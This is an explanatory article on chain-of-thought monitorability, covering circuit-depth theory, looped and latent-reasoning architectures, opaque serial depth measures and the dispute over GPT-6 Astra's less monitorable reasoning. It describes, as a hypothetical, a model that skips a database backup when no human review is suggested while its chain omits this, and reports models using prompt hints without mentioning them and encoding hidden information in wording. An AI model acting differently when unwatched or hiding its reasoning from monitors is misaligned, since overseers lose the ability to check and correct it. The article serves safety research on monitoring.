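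Chains written by current models tend to state their answers openly. In one experiment, He and colleagues cut off the chains of Qwen3-32B on problems from the 2024 AIME. Given the first half of the chain, the model answered 33% of the problems correctly, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of them. Given the first three quarters, it answered 60% correctly, and the correct answer appeared for 68%. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model or benchmark, but shuffling individual tokens lowered it about as much as deleting the chain.

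The drop in accuracy from shuffling tokens is hard to interpret. He et al. attribute it to a loss of order that a single pass can't restore, but they also construct two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly when the chains are intact. After shuffling, one remains perfectly accurate while the other's accuracy falls to nearly 1/60. A drop can therefore result from how the last pass reads the chain, even if the shuffled chain still contains the answer in an easily readable form.

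### Influences that the chain never mentions

A chain can be written in plain English and be necessary for the task, yet still leave out something that matters. Suppose a model plans a long database migration and skips the backup whenever nothing in the prompt suggests that a person will review the work. The migration may need many dependent steps, which the model has to work through in the chain. But it needs only a few layers to detect whether the prompt mentions a review. The model can repeat that check in every forward pass and adjust the token it writes, so the chain could describe the entire migration without mentioning that the backup depends on whether the prompt suggests a review.

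The gap between necessary and complete reasoning also appears in practice. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments that inserted hints into prompts and checked whether reasoning models mentioned the hints they used. In some settings the models did so less than 20% of the time, though in others much more often. Using a hint takes little serial computation, so the circuit bounds give no reason to expect that a model would mention the hint.

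### Why people can read today's chains

Korbak and colleagues base their case for legibility on a natural language prior, their term for the habits that models pick up from human text. Using words with their usual meanings helps a model predict that text, and later training starts from this habit. A model that has read thousands of puzzle explanations is likely to write BCADE for a row of cups, even though Q2 would work equally well.

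"Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought" turns this argument into two conditions. Training should directly push the text towards imitating human writing or looking good to human judges, and other training pressures should be weak by comparison. An ordinary chat model that reasons when prompted meets both conditions. Reasoning models are less certain, because reinforcement learning rewards their chains for leading to correct answers. According to the paper, this pressure was still much weaker than the pressure from pretraining in models at the time, but scaling it up could make chains less readable.

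Korbak and colleagues list more ways in which the habit could weaken:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only results gives a model no reason to stay legible, and earlier language models trained on such rewards sometimes drifted away from readable English.
- Developers may train the chain itself to look harmless or to follow a certain style, which can make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.
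- Training the final answers to please human raters can change the chain as well, because the same weights produce both.
- New architectures may feed hidden vectors back into the network in place of tokens, and those vectors need not resemble language.

None of these changes would affect the circuit bounds, so a model could need its chain just as much after such training as before, even if people understood less of it. In some tests so far, though, models that could not do a task without a chain also struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

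Developers can test whether a chain carries hidden information by replacing it with a paraphrase that means the same thing to a human reader and measuring whether the model still gets the right answer. Paraphrasing would destroy a code based on "big" and "large", so a model that relied on the code would do worse. Unfamiliar wording can also lower accuracy even when the chain hides nothing, so Roger, who ran such a test in 2025, first gave the models a little training on the paraphrased chains. However, the test can't detect the condition about the backup, because the model works that out again from the prompt, which paraphrasing the chain doesn't change.

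## Architectures that add depth without tokens

The argument for written reasoning assumes that a model goes through its layers once per token, and that only the token carries results from the top layer back to the bottom. Both are true of the standard transformer, but developers can build models that work differently. A network that sends hidden vectors back through its layers can work through a long series of dependent steps without writing anything. Following the five cups would still take depth, but the model could get it from repeated passes through its layers instead of from text.

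### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends its vectors through some or all of its layers more than once before it produces a token, using the same weights each time. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the small open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B as a simple example. After the vectors pass through all 22 of its layers, they go through the same layers again, so each token gets 44 layers of computation from 22 layers of weights. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times, so each token gets 192 layers of computation.

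Looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not the amount of computation. The second run requires as much arithmetic as 22 new layers would, and the model stores as many intermediate vectors for later tokens to attend to. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two runs because further runs added little accuracy and made training slower and less stable.

In 2025, Geiping and colleagues presented an experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a repeating block of four layers, and two closing layers. Whoever runs the model chooses how many times the block repeats. With 64 repetitions, each token passes through 260 layers. According to Raschka, accuracy on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight repetitions, while school math problems and programming tasks benefited from more.

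Developers have a commercial reason to use loops. Raschka cites a September 2026 study in which looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute than ordinary models to predict text equally well. The models compared had similar total size, computation per token and storage for intermediate vectors.

### Passing hidden vectors from step to step

Once a looped model writes a token, it starts again from the bottom layer. A continuous latent chain doesn't write a token between steps. In COCONUT (Hao et al., 2024), the model feeds the vector from its top layer directly into its bottom layer as the next input. A model following the cups could hold the row BCADE in this vector, update it to BCEDA in the next step, and print only the final row. A thousand such steps through an 80-layer network form a path of 80,000 layers.

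A vector can also hold far more information than a token. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds up to 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a token.

Some designs combine written tokens with hidden computation. The full-bandwidth transformer, which Raschka also describes, writes ordinary tokens but adds the previous step's top-layer vector to each new input, so a long hidden computation can run alongside a readable chain. In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written chains on math problems without lowering accuracy, but the chains were no longer shorter after the model was trained to follow instructions.

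A recurrent layer keeps a state that it updates at every token, so the state at token 1,000 can be the result of 1,000 updates in a row. How much depth this adds depends on the form of the updates. Mamba and DeltaNets, two recent designs, use linear updates. Two linear updates can be combined into one, so the pairwise method for the cups works here too, and about ten rounds of combining can replace a thousand updates. For this reason Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts these designs as only moderately deeper than ordinary transformers, even though computers usually run them one token at a time. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function after every update, and no general shortcut is known for them.

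### What looping adds in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on padding and TC0 also covers networks that repeat a block of layers more times as the input gets longer. If the input contains polynomially many padding tokens and the number of repetitions grows like $(\log n)^d$ for some $d \ge 1$, these networks compute exactly the class TC$^d$. TC$^d$ circuits have the same gates and size limit as TC0 circuits, but their depth can grow in proportion to $(\log n)^d$.

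One half of the proof is easy because each repetition is a constant-depth circuit and the repetitions run one after another. The other half shows that the network can simulate any circuit family in TC$^d$. The network first computes the wiring of the circuit for the given input length. A program with memory proportional to $\log n$ can do this, and a network with about $\log n$ repetitions can run any such program because it can solve reachability. The network then uses further repetitions to evaluate the circuit level by level.

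With $d = 1$, the class already contains the five-cups, logical-formula and reachability problems. The union of these classes over all $d$ is NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a power of $\log n$. P-complete problems such as Rule 110 probably lie outside NC, so they would need more repetitions or a written chain.

The theorem applies only when the number of loops grows with the input length. Nanbeige always uses two loops, which at most doubles its circuit depth and so keeps it constant. Even a model with a fixed 64 loops stays in TC0, so asymptotic theorems do not distinguish it from a model without loops.

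At realistic input lengths, a few extra loops can help a lot. In Merrill and Sabharwal's log-depth construction for the cups, going from eight repetitions to sixteen raises the number of swaps it is guaranteed to track from 256 to 65,536. Loops help much less with a task like repeated SHA-1, which has no known shortcut. Even if one layer could do a whole round, an 80-layer network would have to run 500 times to complete the 40,000 rounds.

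### A measure of hidden depth

Comparing such different designs requires a common measure. The number of layers is a poor one, because it is unclear whether a normalization step counts as a layer, or how many ordinary layers an unusual one is worth. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 to use circuit depth instead. Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a network that computes a function $f_\theta$ is

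$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$ and have a size polynomial in the number of parameters, and $P$ ranges over the paths through $C$.

These gates take at most two inputs, so adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds. The circuits behind the TC0 theorem have gates that take any number of inputs, and they add $n$ numbers in constant depth. The figure of 2,323 for an 80-layer model is the depth of that kind of circuit, so it isn't comparable with the figures below.

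A system's opaque serial depth depends on which points are marked as interpretable nodes, the paper's term for points where the system produces something people can read. In an ordinary language model, every token is an interpretable node. For each such node $u$, let $f^u$ be the function that computes $u$ from the nearest interpretable nodes before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest value of $\mathrm{Depth}(f^u)$. A model that writes 10,000 ordinary tokens does a very long computation, but its opaque serial depth is only that of one forward pass.

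Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | none, as there is one input | 1 | 2 |
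| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2, for four products | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2, for four products | none | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Depth increases with width, but slowly. Making both hidden layers 1,024 units wide would raise the number of rounds per addition from 2 to 10 and the total from 9 to 25.

The 9 is an upper bound, because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. The exact depth of this network is 1. With its weights fixed, the network turns one number into another, and the graph of that function consists of straight pieces. The definition allows any such function as a single gate. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for large networks, so in practice people count the steps in the network as its designers wrote it.

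### The figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. $T$ is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | At the greatest length the model supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
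| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the text's length adds between 8 and 20 to these bounds. Most of the depth comes from the layers, and a model with 27 times as many parameters is only 2.6 times as deep. The paper also provides a program that reads a model's code and computes a bound within seconds. The program's bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some ways of merging steps.

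These figures are upper bounds on how many dependent steps a network's depth allows between tokens. They don't measure ability, because training determines whether the network uses those steps for anything. A copy of Gemma 3 27B with random weights would have the same bound of 11,662, although it could not do anything useful.

The measure is more useful for comparing architectures. In the next table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the width of the vectors, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The last column gives the longest run of layers or state updates between readable outputs, for 80 layers and 1,000 tokens or hidden steps.

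| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes text | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 80 |
| The same, looped $k$ times | $kL(\log T + \log D)$ | 160 for two loops |
| Recurrent network with nonlinear updates | $(L + T)\log D$ | 1,080 |
| Latent chain of $T_c$ hidden steps | $L\,T_c(\log T + \log D)$ | 80,000 |
| Memory that stores hidden vectors between conversations | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | grows with use |

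The memory has no limit because a model can read a stored vector, compute with it, write back the result, and repeat this in the next conversation.

A model's opaque serial depth depends on which nodes count as interpretable. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once, then revises the draft repeatedly. If people can read the drafts, the model's opaque serial depth is that of a single revision. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of readable drafts may not explain how the model got from one to the next, whereas an ordinary chain of thought often does. They suggest testing interpretability by asking questions about a model's reasoning and checking whether an observer can answer them from the intermediate text alone.

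### A rule that developers can apply before training

Redwood Research proposed a more specific version of the measure in 2026, which it wants AI companies to report publicly. Its rule for interpretable nodes depends on how developers built the model, so they can apply it before training begins. A node counts if it meets three conditions:

- The model started out, at that node, by learning to imitate material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
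- The node can output only tokens that got their meaning from this early training, apart from a few markers with a known purpose.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden vectors.

COCONUT's vectors don't count as interpretable under Redwood's rule because they are not tokens. The abstract tokens in "Thinking Without Words" don't count either, because they are symbols that never occurred in human text. A chain that drifts into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as interpretable, which Redwood accepts so that the rule doesn't depend on how training turns out. A low figure therefore does not guarantee that people can read the chain.

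Redwood also allows more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and caps circuits at $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer, this gives a depth of roughly

$$\text{layers} \times \big(4\lceil\log_2 \text{width}\rceil + \lceil\log_2 \text{length}\rceil + 17\big).$$

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the last two figures, rounded up to whole numbers, are 11 and 15, so the formula gives $26 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976$.

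A detailed count is slightly lower. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens. Each of these layers has depth 73, with 45 for attention and 28 for the feed-forward network. In the other four layers, attention covers the whole text, so a sum takes 6 more rounds and each layer has depth 79. Choosing the output token adds 32. The total is $22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$.

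Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model was 4,490, more than twice as high, because their simpler gates need several steps to do what Redwood's do in one. Bounds can therefore be compared meaningfully only when they are calculated under the same rules.

By Redwood's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. An 80-layer model with vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 262,144 tokens has a depth of 6,960 by the same count. Looping it twice would give 13,920, still within the current range, while a latent chain of 1,000 steps would give about seven million.

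Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. Among open-weight models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Redwood expects depth to double every three to four years.

Depth and ability can vary independently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth figure because each of its 61 layers twice runs a normalization procedure of depth 100, which adds 12,200. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do hidden planning, and Redwood calls the high figure a flaw in the definition of depth. Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply long numbers without a chain of thought, and the network's depth stayed the same.

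### GPT-6 Astra

Hidden depth became publicly disputed in September 2026. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a new technique that would make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, pointed out that Pachocki did not deny the looping. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's statement.

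Reports differ on whether OpenAI has confirmed more than this. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would confirm that it uses looping. Raschka considers looping highly likely but unconfirmed, and notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

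OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so "within a factor of two" doesn't give an absolute figure. It also doesn't compare Astra with the models just before it. Redwood Research thinks those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep. Redwood estimates that an increase of that size would ordinarily take several years, but it is still tiny compared with the depth a latent chain would add.

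OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in tests on destructive actions and on some health questions.

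### Architecture or general capability

Korbak, first author on the chain-of-thought monitorability paper and now at OpenAI, attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence. He and his colleagues found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations of models, this control has risen along with the ability to solve tasks without a chain of thought. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the increase in control.

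Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) gave a fuller explanation in *An Alien Mind*, with three causes, none of them architectural. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the chain of thought. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

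Raschka agrees that looping is probably not a major cause. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens for similar results, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer. A looped model still writes a chain and just does more computation before each token.

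The essay *astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend. It also notes that in March 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its chain of thought, the opposite of what happened with Astra. On this view, something else has changed, and the candidates include looping and accidental training pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood calls the cause unclear and considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

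Architecture could be part of the cause even if OpenAI's explanation is right. OpenAI is most confident about Astra's control over its reasoning chain, but most of the loss in monitorability comes from chains being short. They may be short because Astra can do more without them, which Pachocki credits to better pretraining. But the study of compute savings found that looping can itself improve pretraining, and a model can be smarter partly because it is deeper.

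Circuit theory can't be used to decide between them, because doubling a network's depth changes no complexity class. Doubling the depth could greatly extend what the network does in one pass on tasks with a pairwise shortcut. But many models fall far short of what their depth already allows, so better training could have the same effect without new layers. The most direct test would be to train two versions of a model on the same data with equal compute, one with loops and one without, and compare how much they write and how much a monitor can learn from it. OpenAI could run this test, but outsiders can do less. The UK AI Security Institute has tested how Astra performs without reasoning, but researchers without special access can't, because OpenAI does not offer that mode to the public.

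Nothing published since has settled what Astra's architecture is. Redwood still treated it as uncertain in its assessment, written after the system card came out.

The two camps are closer on what should happen next. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote before the release that the reported change might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt expected Astra itself to still rely on its written chain of thought, but worried mainly that OpenAI or its competitors would scale up the hidden reasoning until models hardly needed text. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about a model with twice the effective layers of GPT-4, but did worry about a gradual move to many loops. Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trains a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest in the current era of AI, and called on companies to commit to never training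 one.

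## Measured performance with and without written steps

Researchers can also measure how well an existing model does when it must answer without writing reasoning tokens, which is called its no-CoT capability. The score depends on the model's layers, its training and anything it has memorised, so a low score doesn't prove that every network would need a chain of thought for the task. A high score does show that this model can do the task without one, a question the circuit bounds leave open for almost every real task.

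### How researchers take the chain away

To test an ordinary chat model without written steps, researchers tell it to answer directly and limit the length of its output. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) allowed 32 tokens for school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and 2,048 when the model was supposed to write out its steps. Reasoning models write their chain in a marked-off section before the answer. He and colleagues replace the text in this section or leave it empty, block the marker that would reopen it, and begin the final answer themselves, so the model only has to fill in the result. With closed models, outsiders depend on the settings the company offers. The measured need for a chain is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it.

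Hidden reasoning can distort this difference, because some public interfaces don't let users switch it off. The LessWrong user draganover (2026) ran into this problem when comparing many models' no-CoT scores in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that analysis, draganover excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of samples and marked any remaining samples with reasoning as wrong. This avoids giving credit for hidden steps, but a model that reasoned on 9% of samples could lose up to nine percentage points.

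A model can also write steps in the answer itself. The 32-token cap allows 32 forward passes, which is enough to write "5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 8 = 52". Kurtulush acknowledges that the cap doesn't enforce a single pass and only prevents long working. For programming tasks, the cap is 256 tokens because the model has to write a whole function, and each line of code can build on the lines before it.

Memorised answers are harder to detect. In 2018, no system did significantly better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The three models that Kurtulush tested score between 82% and 95% on it without written steps. These models are far more capable than the 2018 systems, but they may also have seen the questions during training. Recalling a stored answer takes one lookup, however much reasoning the question would otherwise need.

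Unfamiliar prompts push scores in the other direction. Training a model to reason at length rarely exposes it to a reasoning section full of random tokens. One Qwen3-8B checkpoint in He and colleagues' experiments solved 78% of MATH-500 with its chain. Without the chain, it solved 27% when the section was empty or repeated the question, 19% when it held filler, and 16% when it held random tokens. None of these replacements contains anything from the chain, so at least some of the difference among their scores comes from how the model reacts to odd text. Some models give no answer when forced to reply immediately, and counting those cases as errors makes the chain look more necessary than it may be.

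### Qwen3 on rotations, coins and marked items

The word problems that He and colleagues gave Qwen3 are a useful test because theory sets an upper limit on performance for long lists. The next table shows results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. Each cell gives accuracy on 200 problems, first with a chain of up to 2,048 tokens, then with filler in its place.

| Task | Guessing rate | 4 items | 8 items | 16 items | Can one pass solve it at every length? |
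|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 2% | 62% / 1% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Z60 | 2% | 60% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% | yes |
| A4 × Z5 | 2% | 65% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% | yes |
| Parity of coin flips | 50% | 64% / 56% | 72% / 44% | 91% / 48% | yes |
| Counting marked items | not given | 99% / 97% | 97% / 38% | 97% / 17% | yes |

The low scores on A5 with filler don't confirm the theory, because scores are just as low for lists of only four elements, and on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where one pass can succeed. The circuit bound therefore can't explain them.

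A second caution is that falling accuracy on longer inputs does not show that a task is serial. In counting without a chain, accuracy falls steadily from 97% to 17% as the text gets longer, as one would expect if the task outgrew the network's depth, yet a constant-depth circuit can count. Similarly, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off fell to chance on Tomlinson and colleagues' majority test, a problem that can be solved by taking a single average.

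Before running the experiment, He and colleagues predicted almost no loss in accuracy on the two solvable groups and on counting, and the largest losses on A5 and parity. They report that this prediction failed. The failure is compatible with their theorem, which gives only an upper bound on accuracy after erasure.

More likely, Qwen3 has never learned to do these tasks in one pass. It would have to look up the result of the first rotation in the prompt, carry it to a later layer, and use it to find the next entry. Ordinary text would not have trained it to do that four times in a row. The prompt also does not show that Z60 is addition, because it uses the same 60 orientation names for all three groups.

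Depth alone also doesn't explain the results with a chain. Accuracy on A5 drops from 62% with four rotations to 4% with sixteen, and He and colleagues connect this decline with their theorem that a chain has to grow with the input. But a limit of 2,048 tokens allows 128 tokens for each of sixteen rotations, while the theory needs about one. If the model made mistakes independently and at the same rate at each step, 62% accuracy over four steps would mean about 89% accuracy per step, which predicts 38% for eight steps and 15% for sixteen. The measured values are lower, so errors may become more frequent as the prompt grows, or some chains may reach the token limit.

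When He and colleagues varied the length of the chain from zero to 2,048 tokens, it helped only from 512 tokens on. A four-step problem doesn't require 512 dependent steps, but the model writes in full sentences, restates the rules and checks itself, so a chain cut off after 100 tokens may not have reached the second rotation. The length at which a chain starts to help therefore depends partly on the model's writing style.

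### Erasing and shuffling worked mathematics

Accuracy losses are larger on competition problems, but no one knows the highest accuracy models could reach there without written steps. He et al. erased the reasoning chains of Qwen3-32B and of three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which have 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B was the only model they tested on AIME, where its accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems.

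These large effects show that these models rely on the chain. They don't show that the problems are serial, because erasing the chain also caused accuracy to collapse on Z60, which isn't a serial problem.

Without a chain, the four models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. Unless the models had memorised the answers, they didn't need written steps for these problems. The computation fitted into the layers and a short answer. It was still serial, since 64 layers are 64 steps in series and the forced answer could add up to 64 tokens. He and colleagues' description of the problems as solved "without any serial computation" is therefore too strong.

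The loss stayed roughly constant across model sizes even though the surviving share grew. He and colleagues take this to mean that a larger model solves more problems in one pass without reducing the number that need a chain. That number can stay the same if, as models grow, some problems stop needing a chain while others that were out of reach become solvable with one. A benchmark with a fixed set of problems will eventually run out of problems that were out of reach, and then the loss has to shrink.

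The shuffling tests are easier for the model than the erasing tests. A shuffled chain still contains a sentence like "so the answer is 204", and the final pass only has to find it. This explains why accuracy hardly changed. The order of the sentences may still have mattered when the model wrote them, because they were shuffled only after it had worked out the answer.

When the individual tokens were shuffled, accuracy was zero on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, although 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains still contained the correct answer. A simpler explanation than the loss of order, which He and colleagues cite, is that the chains no longer showed which tokens were the answer. Thousands of scrambled tokens from a piece of mathematics include many short numbers, so a one-digit answer would appear largely by chance, and no amount of depth would help a model identify it.

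He and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, rewarding some for correct answers and others effectively at random. Across 19 checkpoints, accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 56% to 95% with the chain and from 19% to 33% with filler. The gap appeared under both rewards, so it doesn't depend on training the model to reason correctly. They excluded three more checkpoints whose final answers didn't depend on the chain. For each of these, accuracy was the same with every replacement, and never above 33%.

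### Where a chain helps and where it hurts

Kurtulush asked whether the gain from a chain of thought depends on the kind of task. He tested three chat models from 2024 that have no hidden reasoning phase on five standard benchmarks, using 164 questions from HumanEval and 800 from each of the others. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark to a complexity class before analysing the results. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without a chain of thought and then with one.

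| Benchmark | Content | Assigned class | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school word problems | P-complete | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | competition problems | P-complete | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | multiple choice in 57 subjects | TC0 | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | TC0 | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
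| HumanEval | short Python functions | L | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The chain adds 54 to 68 points in mathematics and almost nothing on the multiple-choice questions. This fits an earlier review by Sprague and colleagues, which Kurtulush cites as background. Across more than 100 papers and 20 datasets, it found that chains help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On MMLU, 95% of the total gain came from questions where the text or the model's response contained an equals sign.

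Kurtulush had also predicted that a chain might hurt performance on the shallow tasks by adding noise to answers the model could give immediately. That did not happen on MMLU or ARC-Challenge for any of the three models. The one clear case of harm is Qwen-2.5-7B on HumanEval, where the score fell by almost 29 points with a chain. The set-up may be responsible, because without a chain this model beat the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family by 12 points, an implausible ranking of their programming ability.

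The complexity classes explain less than the table suggests. P-complete describes problems whose number of steps can grow without limit, but GSM8K problems have two to eight steps, and a circuit of fixed depth can do eight arithmetic operations on numbers of limited size. The lower bound by Chen and colleagues that inspired the study doesn't explain the results either. Kurtulush calculates that even for the smallest model, the bound would apply only to prompts of about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, and treats it as motivation for the hypotheses.

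The labels are also uncertain. Kurtulush planned to check them against the judgement of another language model, with a target of 0.7 for Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.29. According to Kurtulush, this undermines the study's finer labels for each benchmark but not the three broad classes. The overall correlation between class and gain, 0.66, is based on 15 results from only five benchmarks.

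A comparison within the benchmarks is more useful because it doesn't need the labels. Accuracy without a chain fell as the number of dependent steps in a question rose, while accuracy with a chain stayed roughly the same. This would happen if deeper questions used up the layers, but also if each silent step had some chance of going wrong. A model with a 70% success rate per step would solve 49% of two-step problems and 6% of eight-step problems, however many layers it had to spare.

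Accuracy without written steps does not consistently rise with the number of layers, as it should if depth were the main constraint. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers and does best in mathematics, but Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, does worse than Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28, scoring 4.7% against 16.8% on MATH. Training must account for much of that gap. It also made a large difference in a 2021 experiment on GSM8K. Kurtulush reports that a six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to give only the final answer had an accuracy of 5.2%, compared with 20.6% for the version that wrote out the steps.

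### Difficulty is a poor guide

Newer models differ more from one another. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot gave models from several developers five kinds of small multiple-choice puzzle (A to D), each at three levels of difficulty. Dhoot measured the need for a chain of thought as accuracy with one minus accuracy when the model had to answer immediately. With a chain, nearly every model solved nearly every puzzle, so this difference depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the immediate answers.

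Almost all the models could solve short logic puzzles without written steps, such as finding the option other than A that is in an odd-numbered position, counting A as first (the answer is C). OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed written steps for these puzzles. Most models needed them for puzzles with multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Which tasks require reasoning tokens therefore depends on the model.

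The need for written steps also didn't simply rise with difficulty. Within each kind of puzzle, immediate answers were about as accurate at the hardest level as at the easiest. For example, a model's success or failure at multiplying three-digit numbers carried over to longer ones.

One possible reason is that a harder puzzle can take no more work than an easier one for a model that knows the right rule. One of the multiplication tasks is to find the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, and a harder one uses 42,098 × 4,657, which would take longer on paper. Only the last two digits of each number affect this remainder, because 100 is divisible by 4. For the first product, 81 leaves a remainder of 1 and 50 leaves 2, so the answer is 1 × 2 = 2. For the second, 98 leaves 2 and 57 leaves 1, so the answer is again 2.

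Another kind of puzzle does contain a series of dependent steps. One example starts with 3 and, three times, multiplies by 83, adds 15 and keeps the remainder after division by 97, giving 70, 5 and 42. The hardest level has eight such steps, but any two consecutive steps can be combined into a single multiplication and addition, so the pairwise method needs only three rounds. The levels therefore differ by no more than a round or two of depth. The difficulty people perceive is only loosely related to the depth a circuit needs, and these tests mainly varied perceived difficulty.

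Dhoot also found that models often gave no answer when forced to respond immediately, especially OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. The results above exclude those cases. Counting them as errors makes both models look more dependent on a chain of thought, but the overall pattern stays much the same.

### How fast no-CoT capability is growing

To follow progress over time, researchers often convert scores into a time horizon. They first estimate how long each task takes a person. Then they fit a curve such as

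$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines, and $h$ is the horizon. At $t = h$ the model succeeds half the time.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt applied this method to fairly easy competition mathematics problems that models answered without a chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every nine months. Claude Opus 4.5, with its reasoning on, also estimated how long a typical contestant would need. Greenblatt did not time any people, so the trend is more trustworthy than the number of minutes.

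OpenAI has since studied what drives this growth. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that no-CoT reasoning improves when the base model has lower perplexity, and that some changes of architecture improve it too. A base model is the network after it has learned to predict text and before any further training. Its perplexity is

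$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big),$$

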